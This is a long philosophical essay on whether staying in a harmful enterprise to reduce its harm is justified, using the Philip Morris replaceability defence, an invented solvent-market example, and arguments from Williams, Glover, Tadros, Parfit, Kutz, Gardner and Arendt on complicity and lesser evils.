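# May one keep taking part in a harmful enterprise while making it less harmful?

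## The question and the example used throughout

Some organised enterprises, such as the tobacco trade or an unjust war, go on for years while foreseeably harming people or exposing them to serious risk. A participant, meaning anyone whose actions help to carry the enterprise on, can sometimes make it less harmful by staying. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to stay or only an excuse. Their disagreement draws on older debates about the lesser evil, complicity (moral responsibility for a wrong that one contributes to or takes part in but does not carry out alone), and "dirty hands" (the idea that political leaders must sometimes do wrong to do right).

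In September 2017 a group of campaigners asked Philip Morris International, the cigarette maker, to stop selling cigarettes immediately. The chief executive, André Calantzopoulos, refused in the company's *Open Response to Letter of 14 September 2017* (2017). He wrote that the company had about 15 per cent of the world market, or some 150 million smokers. He argued that if it stopped overnight, legal and illegal competitors would supply the same people, and society would not benefit. By staying in business, he wrote, the company could move smokers to less harmful products, such as devices that heat tobacco without burning it. He expected at least 40 million of its customers to have switched by 2025.

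His critics doubted that he meant it. In *If Philip Morris Is Serious*, the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids recalled a Philip Morris vice-president who said in 1954 that the company would stop business "tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful, and a chief executive who said in 1997 that he would shut production down "instantly" on evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarettes still made up almost all of Philip Morris International's business. By Calantzopoulos's own figures, the new products made up only 4 per cent of sales volume, though they took 30 per cent of the marketing and sales budget.

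Suppose, though, that he was sincere and his forecast was sound. The complaint about broken promises would no longer apply, but one could still hold that a company may not sell a product that kills its customers, even if others would sell it to them. The philosophical question is whether that view is right.

### Reducing, continuing and joining

People who argue about such cases often confuse three questions. One is whether a participant who continues must reduce the harm. Nearly everyone says yes, including those who think she should have stopped already. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only if one is already breaking another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts an example from Cécile Fabre's work on the ethics of spying. A state that plans an unjust war has no right to spy on its intended victim in order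 to wage it. But spying might reveal that a suspected military target is civilian, and Fabre holds that the state may then be permitted to spy, or even have a duty to. She does not conclude that this makes the war more permissible. The spying still carries a "moral taint", meaning that something still counts against the state even though it took the best course available once it had chosen war.

Whether reducing the harm makes it permissible to continue is a separate and much harder question. A factory that ought to fit filters if it keeps running may still be one that ought to close. Inferring permission to continue from the duty to reduce harm requires a further premise, usually a lesser-evil justification, the claim that a harmful act is permissible because every available alternative would do substantially more harm.

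An outsider may also wonder whether to join an enterprise in order to improve it from within. Victor Tadros has defended taking part in a war that one knows to be unjust so as to make the fighting more restrained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a single recruit could hardly expect to do enough good to justify the wrongs he would have to commit or condone, since an army would allow him little freedom and press him hard to kill. This objection depends on the recruit's lack of influence, so it has less force against someone who would join with real power, such as a general. The same entry is more lenient towards a conscript who does what he can to limit the damage. How a person came to be involved therefore seems to matter, and someone could accept Calantzopoulos's case for staying in the cigarette business without thinking it justifies founding a cigarette company.

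### Some distinctions

Someone who pushes a man's head under water does harm, while someone who leaves a man to drown when they could pull him out allows it. Most deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, accept that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it, other things being equal. The philosophical paper *Letting Climate Change* states the doctrine this way. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject the doctrine.

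Calantzopoulos's remark about competitors is a claim of replaceability: someone else would fill the company's place, so withdrawing would prevent little or no harm. Two cases from the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses, count against inferring that a replaceable company merely allows deaths that would have happened anyway. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death; had he stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Sassan, an assassin, shoots his victim while another assassin watches from across the street, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. Franz and Sassan plainly kill, even though someone else would have done so in their place. But Franz does exactly what Hans would have done, so nobody is better off for his being the torturer. The cases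 don't settle what to say about a Franz who stays at his post because he kills fewer prisoners than Hans would.

Aid agencies in the refugee camps of the Congo faced a choice that looks similar. Warring factions exploited the food and medicine, so the agencies helped prolong the conflict by staying, but they would have abandoned people in need if they had left. Jennifer Rubenstein describes such agencies as having "spattered" hands, because other people's actions dirty them. That description does not fit a cigarette maker, because its own product does the harm.

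Causing harm also differs from taking part in it. A packer in a cigarette factory may know that the factory could quickly replace her and that her resignation would not spare a single smoker, and still not want to belong to the business. Philosophers disagree about whether she shares in the wrong. In *Complicity and causality*, Gardner considers the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's suggestion that a wrong can come into the world through a person, and dirty his hands, without his having made any difference to it. Gardner thinks no one can be an accomplice in this way. Other philosophers base complicity on the relation between one person's agency and another's, so on their view the packer may be complicit even if she makes no difference to the harm.

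A defence of staying can be a justification or an excuse. Austin (1956) explained the difference with a dropped tea-tray. If I say I dropped it because an emotional storm was about to break out, I accept responsibility but deny that dropping it was bad. If I say I dropped it because of a wasp, I admit that dropping it was bad but deny full responsibility. Calantzopoulos had an obvious excuse, that no chief executive can simply close down the main business of a public company. He set it aside and assumed for the sake of argument that he could order the sales to stop. He therefore offered a justification, and he needs it to succeed as one. Writers on dirty hands complicate this distinction because they think an act can be justified and its agent still be at fault.

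Finally, a firm can end its own part in a trade, though not the trade itself. An employee can end only her own part, and the firm's part goes on without her. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far), and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed about the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that he believed the company was "trying its best". Neither man could end Anthropic's part by leaving. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic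 Researcher Quits* gives Coxon's explanation as "I thought I can't be part of this anymore". Taken by itself, that is an objection to taking part, and it would stand even if his leaving changed nothing.

### Two firms and a solvent

The following example and its figures are invented. Two firms sell a toxic solvent, and their sales together kill 100 people a year. None of the victims agreed to the risk, which removes one complication of the tobacco case, where smokers have at least some choice. One of the two is "our firm". Its safety manager has worked out reforms that would make the solvent less deadly, and the firm must decide whether to adopt them and stay in the market or leave it.

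| What happens | Deaths a year, both firms together |
|---|---|
| Both firms carry on as before | 100 |
| Our firm leaves and the rival fills the gap | 80 |
| Our firm stays, but its safety manager resigns and her successor runs the reforms | 75 |
| Our firm reforms and stays, and the rival stays too | 60 |
| The rival leaves and our reformed firm stays | 50 |
| Both firms stop | 0 |

If the rival will stay whatever our firm does, our firm saves 20 lives a year by reforming and staying instead of leaving (60 deaths against 80). If the rival will leave, our firm causes 50 deaths a year by staying (50 against none). The rival has no argument from replaceability, because its departure would save 10 lives a year if our reformed firm stayed and 80 if our firm left. Deaths fall to zero only if both firms leave.

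The safety manager saves 15 lives a year by staying, since her successor would reduce deaths only to 75. The firm can say that it saves 20 lives a year by staying in the market, but 15 of those depend on her. With her successor in charge, it would save only 5 (75 deaths against 80).

Suppose that our firm adopts the reforms, the manager stays, and 60 people die in the following year. Whether this is a good result depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare the harm. Compared with the past, there are 40 fewer deaths. Compared with what would have happened if our firm had left, there are 20 fewer. If the people near the solvent have a right not to die from it, the baseline is zero deaths, and there are 60 too many. The manager's own decision needs a separate comparison, because her leaving is a different event from the firm's leaving. There are 15 fewer deaths than if she had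 left.

All of these reports are true. The parties to the tobacco dispute switched between baselines in much the same way. Calantzopoulos used the past as his baseline when he counted more than 3 million people who had given up cigarettes for his company's new product, and the company's departure when he wrote that competitors would step in. The campaigners cited the 6 million people whom smoking kills each year, a figure that is an indictment only if there should be no such deaths. Some of these figures are also harder to know than others. A firm can count last year's deaths, but nobody can observe the 80 who would have died if it had left, and a real firm would have to estimate that number while having an interest in the answer.

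A change of baseline can shift people's judgement even when the facts stay the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the safer plan as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22 per cent chose it. Both descriptions give the same outcome in different words. The solvent case is somewhat different, because "40 fewer" and "20 fewer" compare the outcome with two different situations, and someone who knows only one of these figures is missing a fact.

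According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks that the baseline for distinguishing doing harm from allowing it is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. But she makes an exception for overdetermined harms, where another sufficient cause stands ready, and a market in which the rival fills most of the gap comes close to that exception. Even with this distinction, which baseline should govern the firm's decision is still a moral question, which we cannot settle by arithmetic.

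### Four answers

Philosophers have given four main answers to whether our firm may keep selling the solvent. Some say it may, and perhaps must, because leaving would lead to 80 deaths instead of 60.

Others say our firm must stop, because some of the 60 die from solvent it made and sold, and the rival, not our firm, would be responsible for what the rival did afterwards.

On another view, complicity comes in degrees, and one weighs it against the good that the participant does by staying. The manager might then be right to stay in a firm even if its owners are wrong to keep it open. This view needs a finely graded scale of complicity. The scale Reagle summarises in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* runs from mere closeness to wrongdoers, through contributing to what they do, to fully sharing their plan and actions.

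The remaining answer is that the firm may continue only as a way of getting out. This is called extrication, which means continuing a wrong for a limited time because that is the least harmful way to end it. For example, a government that inherits an unjust war might fight on for a while so that its withdrawal better protects innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands adds that the agent must also try to change the circumstances that forced the choice. While it stayed in the market, our firm would have to work toward the one outcome in which nobody dies, perhaps by pressing for a law that stops both firms at once.

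## The view that continuing is right when leaving would be worse

Our firm defends staying in the solvent trade on the grounds that 60 people a year will die instead of 80. Someone who judges participation by the difference it makes will accept this defence, unless the firm has a better option than staying or leaving.

The best case for this view appeals to the interests of the people at risk. Suppose that a million people live near the solvent and nobody can tell in advance which of them it will kill. Each faces a yearly risk of death of 80 in a million if our firm leaves and 60 in a million if it stays, so each has a reason to want it to stay. If the firm left to avoid taking part in the harm, it would make all of them less safe. Some of the people its solvent kills if it stays would have lived if it had left, but nobody can know beforehand who they are, and staying improves everyone's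 chances.

On this view, our firm has no defence if it stays without reforming, because 100 people die when both firms carry on as before and only 80 die when ours leaves. One need not be a consequentialist to hold the view. Someone who thinks that killing is much worse than letting die can still accept a lesser-evil justification if the difference in deaths is large enough, though she may require a difference of more than 20.

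It also matters whether a successor would do the same harm or more. If the rival would kill the same number of people as our firm does, our firm makes nothing worse by staying, so staying is at most permissible. If the rival would kill more, our firm has a reason to stay, and perhaps a duty.

### George and the keener chemist

The best-known example comes from an opponent of the view, Bernard Williams, in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer as a result. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no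 scruples and would speed up the research. He admits that he wants George partly because of this other man's zeal.

Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, must tell George to accept, and must find the answer obvious. George's family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. He thought this answer rested on a doctrine of "negative responsibility", which holds that if I know a worse outcome will follow unless I act, and I choose not to act, I am responsible for it. He also rejected two ways a utilitarian might try to avoid the answer. A utilitarian cannot give much weight to George's guilt, because if accepting is right, the guilt is irrational. And George is too obscure for his example to influence many people.

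Two years later Jonathan Glover took up the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover saw that a hired killer or the operator of a concentration camp gas chamber could use the same excuse, since somebody will always be willing to do the job, and that most of us would not take it seriously from either. Yet he thought the excuse very hard to fault if one decides moral questions by their consequences. He therefore looked for mistakes about the facts, and found that people who use the excuse often overlook some of the effects of what they do.

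William MacAskill applied the same reasoning to careers in general in his paper "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference" (2014). He measured the good or harm someone does in a job by comparing what happens when she has it with what would happen if the next candidate did. A charity worker then does less good than she seems to if an equally able applicant would have taken her place, and a banker does less harm for the same reason. But the banker may do additional good by giving away half her salary, because the next banker would probably have kept the money. MacAskill concluded that many people could do more good by earning a lot and giving it away than by working for a charity, and he was willing to defend this even for some morally controversial careers.

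### Joining a war to restrain it

In his 2020 book, Victor Tadros defends joining an unjust war to restrain it. He is not a utilitarian, because he thinks harming people is harder to justify than failing to save them. According to Jeremy Williams's review, *To Do, To Die, To Reason Why* (2023), Tadros rejects the idea that belonging to a group can make it permissible to do what would otherwise be unjust. On this view, a soldier has to justify his own part in the war and cannot defend himself by pointing to his country's decision.

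An earlier article, Tadros's *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For* (2016), gives a fuller argument about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tadros thinks the main objection to that war was that it killed too many people for anything it could achieve. But a single soldier on the invading side could not have prevented the war, or the victory, by staying at home. By joining, he could at most have brought the end a little closer, and a short war generally kills fewer people than a long one. His part could therefore be justified even if his government's decision to go to war was not, since the government could have avoided the war.

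One objection is that some of the civilians the soldier kills by accident might have survived if he had stayed at home. Tadros replies that the soldier may have improved every civilian's chances of survival beforehand, including the chances of those he went on to kill. Our firm could say the same to the people who live near its solvent.

A quick victory might also encourage the invader to start another unjust war. Tadros accepts that this is a danger but denies that it always gives a soldier a reason to stay away. A soldier who stays away so that heavy casualties will turn the public against future wars uses some people's suffering as a means of protecting others. Tadros compares him to a doctor who leaves a patient untreated to study the disease. But Tadros sees little objection to a soldier staying away so that a longer war will use up the invader's military strength.

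The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection that the recruit lacks influence does not defeat the Iraq argument, which requires only that each soldier shorten the war slightly. But that argument works only if the invader's victory is better than its defeat, as Tadros thinks it was in Iraq. In a war of extermination, a soldier who hastened victory would be doing harm, and restraint would be the only good he could claim. The objection is hard to answer in that case, because the killings he carried out under orders would be entirely his own.

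The objection is weaker against someone with real power, so it may be right for an officer who approves targets to join and wrong for a rifleman with the same motives. Tadros's claim therefore still holds, but not for everyone who would like to rely on it. The same reasoning supports our safety manager's staying, because her successor would save fewer lives.

### Integrity

Williams thought it would be wrong for George to take the job. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do, and that utilitarians cannot make sense of this. People build their lives around commitments, for example to a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian will count the satisfaction George gets from his commitment, but only as one satisfaction among everybody's, and will expect him to give up the commitment if that would increase the total. In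 George's case it would, because other people want the weapons and the other chemist is eager to make them. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to drop the convictions on which he has built his life because other people's plans have changed the calculation. He argued that this separates the man from his own actions and is, in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity.

This is not the point that George would be miserable in the laboratory. A utilitarian could simply add the misery to the sum.

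One common reply is that George would be keeping his conscience clean at other people's expense. Williams thought this charge of squeamishness misunderstood George's feelings. If George's revulsion were only an unpleasant sensation, giving it much weight might be selfish. But it expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish does not refute that belief.

Williams's other example is harder to reconcile with his appeal to integrity. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim will shoot one. The villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though he denied that one could find this out by asking only the utilitarian's questions. But if Jim may kill one man to save nineteen others, we cannot settle such cases by appealing to integrity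 without also considering what is at stake for other people. Williams doesn't say how much faster than George the other chemist would work. If the other chemist would finish a weapon a year sooner, and a government would use it on a city within that year, George's refusal would be much harder to defend.

Jim's case gives our firm only limited support, though. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, but some of the people our firm's solvent kills would have lived if the firm had left.

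It is also unclear what George is committed to. Williams himself gives abolishing chemical and biological warfare as an example of a cause someone might support. If that is George's cause, he may serve it better by slowing the research from inside than by refusing the job. The objection works only if he is instead committed to never making such weapons himself. Many people have commitments like that, but a defender of George's refusal then has to explain why George's own part matters so much. The most likely explanation is that taking part is wrong in itself, whatever difference it makes.

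Even if the objection succeeds in George's case, it is weaker when applied to a company, because a company has no life to build around a conviction. The safety manager does have such a life, and she might reasonably decline to spend it making a poison somewhat less deadly. The firm's owners have convictions too, but they would have to explain why acting on them justified 20 more deaths a year.

### When nobody fully fills the gap

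Critics who accept the principle may still dispute the facts. When a firm leaves a market, its competitors rarely replace all its sales, because some customers find a substitute and competitors need time to expand. The solvent figures already include this effect, since deaths fall from 100 to 80 if our firm leaves without having reformed. A critic therefore has to show that competitors would replace so few of the sales that deaths would fall below 60, the number who die if our firm reforms and stays.

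The case for staying could easily disappear if the firm has misjudged its rival. Suppose that if the firm leaves, there is a two-in-three chance that the rival will expand as expected and 80 people will die, and a one-in-three chance that it won't expand and only 20 will die. The expected number of deaths if the firm leaves is then 60, so leaving is no longer worse than staying.

George has to estimate more than the speed of the research, and Glover lists several other effects that are neglected. A scientist who turns down weapons work may find more useful research, which the other applicants are less likely to look for because they are probably not choosing jobs by their usefulness to society. If he refuses on principle, he may make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues, whereas a rejected applicant will only grumble about the shortage of jobs. A scientist who has refused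 can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

Glover also imagined a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being dismissed. George's position would be uncomfortably similar, since the world gains from his appointment only if he does the work less well than the other man. Glover thought a consequentialist could justify an occasional lie but would find it much harder to justify constant pretence. Dishonesty in one part of a person's life tends to spread to the rest, and people who come to despise themselves may lose the self-respect they need to behave morally at all. The safety manager avoids this difficulty because she saves lives by doing her job well, and can do so openly.

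If George took the job and the keen chemist found work at another weapons laboratory, George would only have moved the problem. Refusals may also have cumulative effects. Glover described "spirals", in which a change reinforces itself, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. If each chemist who refused made the next one more willing to refuse, a laboratory might eventually be unable to fill its posts, even though it could have replaced any one chemist.

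These are all effects, however, so someone who judges by effects can count them. Glover admitted that one can always describe a case in which they are very small, such as that of a scientist with no standing in his field, a large family to support and hardly any prospect of other work. George is in almost the same position. So these effects are a reason to object to people who say "someone else would do it" and consider nothing else, but they do not show that the principle is false.

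A separate worry is that belief in the argument could do harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's essay, explains that people who accepted the argument might use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. One remedy Glover discusses is keeping the idea secret from most people. A company that defends itself in public, as Philip Morris International did, can hardly do that, since its competitors can read the defence and copy it.

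### Firms that wait for each other

If each solvent firm defends itself by pointing to the other, people keep dying even though both firms could stop. Kagan (2011) describes the general problem that the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference.

Sometimes this rests on a mistake in arithmetic. In an example of Glover's, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. The villagers still lose their whole lunch, but each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his fraction of it, however small, and each bandit's fractions add up to one lunch.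 This does not help with the solvent, because if only our firm left, there would be 20 more deaths rather than slightly less harm.

Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover cites David Lyons's argument that a utilitarian who asks this must describe the act in full, including whatever affects its results. Our firm would have to ask what would happen if every firm stayed in business when its leaving would cause more deaths, and it would reach the same answer as when it considered only itself. A cruder version of the question, which ignores how others will react, can lead to disaster, as in Glover's example of a country that disarms by itself during a nuclear stand-off and is destroyed.

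With the figures used so far, only our firm has a dilemma, because the rival would save lives by leaving whether our firm stayed or left. If both firms acted on the view, both would leave and nobody would die. But suppose that our firm could supply the whole market only by reopening an old and dangerous plant, so that 80 people a year, rather than 50, would die if the rival left and our firm stayed.

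| Deaths a year | The rival stays | The rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Our reformed firm stays | 60 | 80 |
| Our firm stops | 80 | 0 |

Now each firm does best to stay if the other stays and to stop if the other stops. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because each would stop if it could be sure that the other would too. Without that assurance, both might stay for decades. Each could truthfully say that 20 more people would die each year if it alone stopped, although 60 fewer would die each year if both did. J. J. C. Smart, Williams's opponent in their joint book, noticed the circularity in situations of this general kind, where what each person should do depends on what the other does. Companies racing to build AI may face a similar problem.

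Derek Parfit thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit held that both still act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. He counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that a bystander would not be implicated merely because he could be added to the group.

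*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz 2023) uses a larger case of the same kind, in which ten thousand strangers each throw a stone at a man, though ten would have been enough to kill him. Katz argues that every thrower helps cause the death, even though none makes a difference to it.

Under Parfit's principle, our firm and its rival together kill the 60, since all of them would live if both firms stopped. Neither firm can clear itself by showing that it would have saved no one by leaving while the other stayed. But it does not follow that our firm should leave if its rival stays, because 80 people would then die.

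In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan worked out what people in this position should do. In his example, two people each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units of good; if neither does, it is worth 6; if only one does, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but together they have missed the best result. Regan concluded that it isn't enough for each person to do what is best given how everyone else behaves. Each should be ready to cooperate with whoever else is willing, and together the willing should produce the best result they can, given what the unwilling do. For our firm, this means staying and reforming while the rival refuses to stop, and stopping as soon as the rival agrees to stop too.

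Suppose the rival has a probability *p* of stopping, whatever our firm does. If our firm stops, the expected number of deaths is 80(1 − *p*). If it stays, the expected number is 60(1 − *p*) + 80*p*. Stopping is better if *p* is greater than one in five, so it can be better even when the rival will probably continue.

Our firm can do better still by offering to stop if the rival will. If the rival declines, 60 people still die, but if both firms keep to the agreement, nobody does. The offer should stay open, because a rival that refuses this year may accept next year. It also has to be credible, since a rival that doubts it has a reason to stay in business. Our firm could publish its terms, let outsiders inspect its plants, and propose that both firms close their plants in matching stages, so that neither has to trust the other very far at once.

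Most firms that blame their competitors don't offer to stop if the competitors stop too. A firm that says it stays only because others would take its place, but never makes this offer, has passed over the option with the best expected result, and by its own standard it has not justified staying. On this view, if the rival cares only about profit and refuses, the solvent firm may go on selling a product that helps to kill 60 people a year, as long as it keeps the offer open.

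## The view that one must stop taking part

Some philosophers and many campaigners would tell our firm to stop selling now, even if its rival refuses to. They would welcome the firm's offer to stop together, but they don't think that making the offer or adopting the reforms entitles the firm to keep selling in the meantime.

Suppose a man who steals £100 from his neighbour every week decides to take only £40. If he is going to steal, he ought to steal less, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. But the neighbour had a right to all of the money, and giving up £60 does not entitle the thief to the other £40. He would still be wrong to take it even if a greedier thief would replace him when he stopped.

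One can also object to how our firm counts the 20 lives it saves each year. Suppose that, of the 60 people who die when both firms stay, 33 die from our firm's solvent and 27 from the rival's. If our firm left, the rival's solvent would kill 80, which is 53 more. So our firm kills 33 people a year so that its rival kills 53 fewer, and it gets the figure of 20 by subtracting the people it kills from the people it saves from its rival. Most deontologists would forbid it to shoot 33 people to stop the rival from shooting 53. Selling a solvent differs somewhat from shooting, because the firm does not aim at anyone's death, but it knows that people will die and takes money for the product that kills them.

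The safety manager poisons nobody. Anyone who thinks that she must leave too has to explain how she shares in what the firm does.

### Doing one's part in what a group does

The best-known explanation comes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). Large groups cause many of the worst harms, and a single member rarely makes a difference to them. Kutz points out that if people were responsible only for the effects they produce, nobody would be accountable for such harms. His main example is the 1945 bombing of Dresden. No single bomber changed the outcome, but in the chapter *Complicitous Accountability* he holds everyone who took part in the raid accountable for the firestorm.

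According to Kutz, an airman is tied to the firestorm by a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) recounts Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese, and each can say "we had a picnic" as well as "I bought the wine" or "I bought the cheese". An airman can say "we burned Dresden" in the same sense, and Kutz thinks the airman must answer for it whether or not his own bombs made a difference.

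Kutz doesn't deny that people who directly cause a harm have a special responsibility for it. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine corrects a review by John Gardner on this point and describes complicity as an additional layer of responsibility. On this account, our firm is responsible for the 33 deaths because it causes them, and the safety manager is responsible because she willingly does her part in the firm's business.

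The safety manager might reply that she does only the safety work. Kutz considers a similar reply from Miriam, a scientist with pacifist leanings. The Defense Department funds her university laboratory, and the technology she works on will probably go into weapons, but she says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her lab work makes sense only as a contribution to the larger project. He is no less critical of an engineer who dislikes his company's aims but keeps designing control modules that he has reason to believe it puts in land mines. The safety manager's job, too, exists only because the firm sells solvent.

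It doesn't follow that she should resign. Kutz concludes that a willing participant is accountable "in some form", and a person can sometimes answer for her part in a wrong by giving a good reason for it. Under his principle, the packer can't excuse herself by saying that she makes no difference to the cigarette business, but the principle doesn't settle how to judge someone who makes a difference for the better.

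### Whether complicity requires a causal contribution

Gardner thought an accomplice always contributes causally to the wrong, and does so through the person who commits it. Someone who hires a killer helps to cause a death, but the killer does the killing. If I try to help a burglar and my help has no effect on him, I have only attempted to be his accomplice.

Gardner did not think this excuses people who are replaceable. He discussed an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner argued that the dealer makes a difference even if the total would be the same without him, because he adds his own deals and prevents those his competitors would have made. He cannot cancel one against the other, because he is responsible for his own deals in a way that he is not responsible for theirs. He may cite the deals he prevented to justify his own only if he sold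 arms in order to prevent them, which arms dealers hardly ever do.

This test is fairly lenient on a reformer whose net effect is good. Gardner accepted that if kidnappers would torture a hundred people unless he tortured one, he would be justified in torturing the one. A safety manager who stays in order to save 15 lives a year can therefore cite those lives in her defence. The firm's owners can cite the 20 lives only if they stay in business to save them. To find out, we could ask whether they would still stay if the rival closed and leaving would save 50 lives a year. If they would, they are in the arms dealer's position.

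Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied to Gardner with court cases. In New Zealand, a man named Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, by his own account, decided to keep watch outside it. The burglars didn't know he was there, and he never warned them. The court found he was not an accomplice, because the burglary was over before he arrived. Kutz thinks he would have been one if he had come in time, even though the burglary would have gone exactly as it did.

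In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man named Ross, and told a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning Ross. It was unclear whether the warning would have saved him. The court held that Tally was guilty if he had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was guilty, but thinks that taking away a chance that might have come to nothing is not the same as causing a death. Kutz also had in mind the American government lawyers who, after September 2001, wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not protect many detainees. He thought much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, and wanted to show that the lawyers could still be complicit in it.

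For most participants the dispute makes little practical difference. The packer handles cigarettes that people smoke, so she contributes causally even if the factory could easily replace her. But a safety manager who only removes dangers may not contribute to any of the deaths. On Gardner's view she is not an accomplice in that case, unless her work also keeps the firm in business, for example by satisfying an inspector who would otherwise have closed the plant. On Kutz's view she is accountable either way. His court cases give little support to this result, because Larkin wanted the burglary to succeed and Tally wanted Ross dead, whereas the manager may want the solvent trade to end.

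### What a job commits one to

Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz's account depends too much on people's psychology. Kutz argued that Miriam could not keep believing her own excuse, but someone good at self-deception could easily do so. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's description of her job makes sense, given the organisation she works in.

Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the special courts of the SS, the main instrument of Nazi terror. Morgen wanted to rid the SS of corruption and crime. He investigated senior officers so persistently that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, demoted him to private in 1942. A year later Himmler recalled him from the eastern front to look into corruption at the Buchenwald concentration camp. While doing this work, Morgen discovered the extermination of the Jews. He could not prosecute Hitler and Himmler, who were responsible for it, so he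 pursued their subordinates for lesser crimes. He arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders committed outside the official orders, and persuaded a court to issue a warrant against Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. None of this came close to threatening the killing. His most noticeable achievement, a trial in 1944, suited Himmler, who wanted to deter camp commandants from corruption.

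After the war, Morgen asked an American interrogator why he should be in prison when he had investigated war crimes, just as the Americans were doing. Pauer-Studer answers that Morgen could not have been the kind of judge he took himself to be. A judge's work must aim at justice, and in the SS courts it could not, because Hitler was the highest lawgiver and the regime had abolished basic rights. She considers Morgen complicit because he stayed in his post even though he could not coherently describe it in a way that cleared him. She does not think everyone who works for a criminal organisation is complicit in all it does, since some may be trying to subvert it, but she adds that even their integrity may be in doubt while they remain.

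This argument counts less against our safety manager, because her profession aims to reduce danger and the firm lets her do so. She would be much more like Morgen if the firm ignored her advice and used her reports to reassure the public. Morgen's case is also an imperfect test of the view that one must stop, because he achieved so little that someone who judges by results could condemn his staying too.

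Other philosophers object to what a person expresses by working for a harmful enterprise. Donohue (2024), in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, starts from a duty to take reasonable care not to give other people false beliefs through one's conduct. In her example, Betsy drives Adam to a bank knowing that he intends to rob it. Helping Adam could be a reason to drive him only if robbing the bank were permissible, so by driving, Betsy acts as though it were, whatever she believes. Donohue thinks Betsy is complicit even if she tells Adam throughout the journey that robbery is wrong, but acknowledges that others disagree.

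A reformer is more like Betsy if she drove only to protect Adam from harm. Donohue says that this intention would not settle what her driving expressed, and that we would need to know more about the context. So a reformer's participation may not express approval. Few people think a prison doctor approves of every sentence. If the safety manager publicly called for a ban on the solvent, people would be unlikely to take her job as an endorsement of it. If she said nothing, they might. Donohue, who faults a company director for knowing of serious wrongdoing and never objecting, would probably fault her silence too. Aragon and Jaggar (2018), in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*, take a similar view of the industry that employs migrant domestic workers. They say that people who take part in it typically reinforce its unjust practices but may also be able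 to disrupt them.

### Lesser evils in politics

After the war, some officials who had served under the Nazis said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Hannah Arendt, a political writer who had fled Nazi Germany, replied in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." She thought the Nazis had exploited people's willingness to accept a lesser evil. People went along with one measure against the Jews after another because refusing seemed likely to make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She also argued that a government depends on the people who carry out its orders, and would be helpless if enough of them withdrew their support.

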